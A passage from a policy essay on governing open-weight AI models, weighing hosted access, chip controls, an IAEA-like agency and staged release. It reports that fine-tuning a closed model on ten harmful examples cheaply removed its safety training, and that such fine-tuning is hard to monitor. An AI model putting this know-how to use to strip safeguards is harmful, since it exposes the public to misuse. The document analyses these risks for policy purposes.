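This control is incomplete, because many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models for a fee. Gomes therefore argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness. In one experiment he cites, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples compromised its safety training for less than 20 cents.

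Keeping the weights private still helps, although the experiment shows that it is not a sufficient safeguard. The company can inspect the training data, test the altered model and delete it. Qi and colleagues note that harmful fine-tuning can be hard to monitor, so some attackers will get past these checks. Even then, the altered model stays on the company's computers, so the attacker cannot give copies to other people.

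Gomes also warns that restrictions could push users towards smuggling, foreign providers and informal channels that are harder to monitor. His best evidence is the illegal trade in AI chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. This trade shows that people evade controls on a valuable technology, but it is weaker evidence about models, since people might accept hosted access to a model more readily than going without chips.

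Dependence is a stronger objection. Only 39 countries host large public cloud centres, and 30 of them have the processors that AI needs, according to figures Gomes cites. Elsewhere, people who use hosted models often must send their data abroad and trust that a foreign company or government will not cut them off. An open-weight model that runs on local computers avoids this. Fuel leasing creates a similar dependence, because customers give up their own plants and rely on the supplier. Hatz says the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. Countries without leading AI companies could see a rule against open weights the same way.

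Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes offering these countries something in return. An international agency would spread the benefits of AI and check compliance with safety rules, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, and countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. These chips are easier to control than most nuclear equipment because many of the steps in making them are each carried out by only one to three companies. But the plan targets the training of very large new models. Fine-tuning a published model takes far less computing and could easily escape notice.

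Hosted access also restricts a dangerous ability only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. In that time, a developer could warn the people most at risk and help them prepare, but it would have to start immediately.

Some developers have offered hosted access to a model before releasing its weights. When Z.AI, which wrote the risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first gave access to selected security partners, who tested the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely. Publishing the weights was the only step Z.AI could not reverse, and it did so only after completing its safety evaluations.
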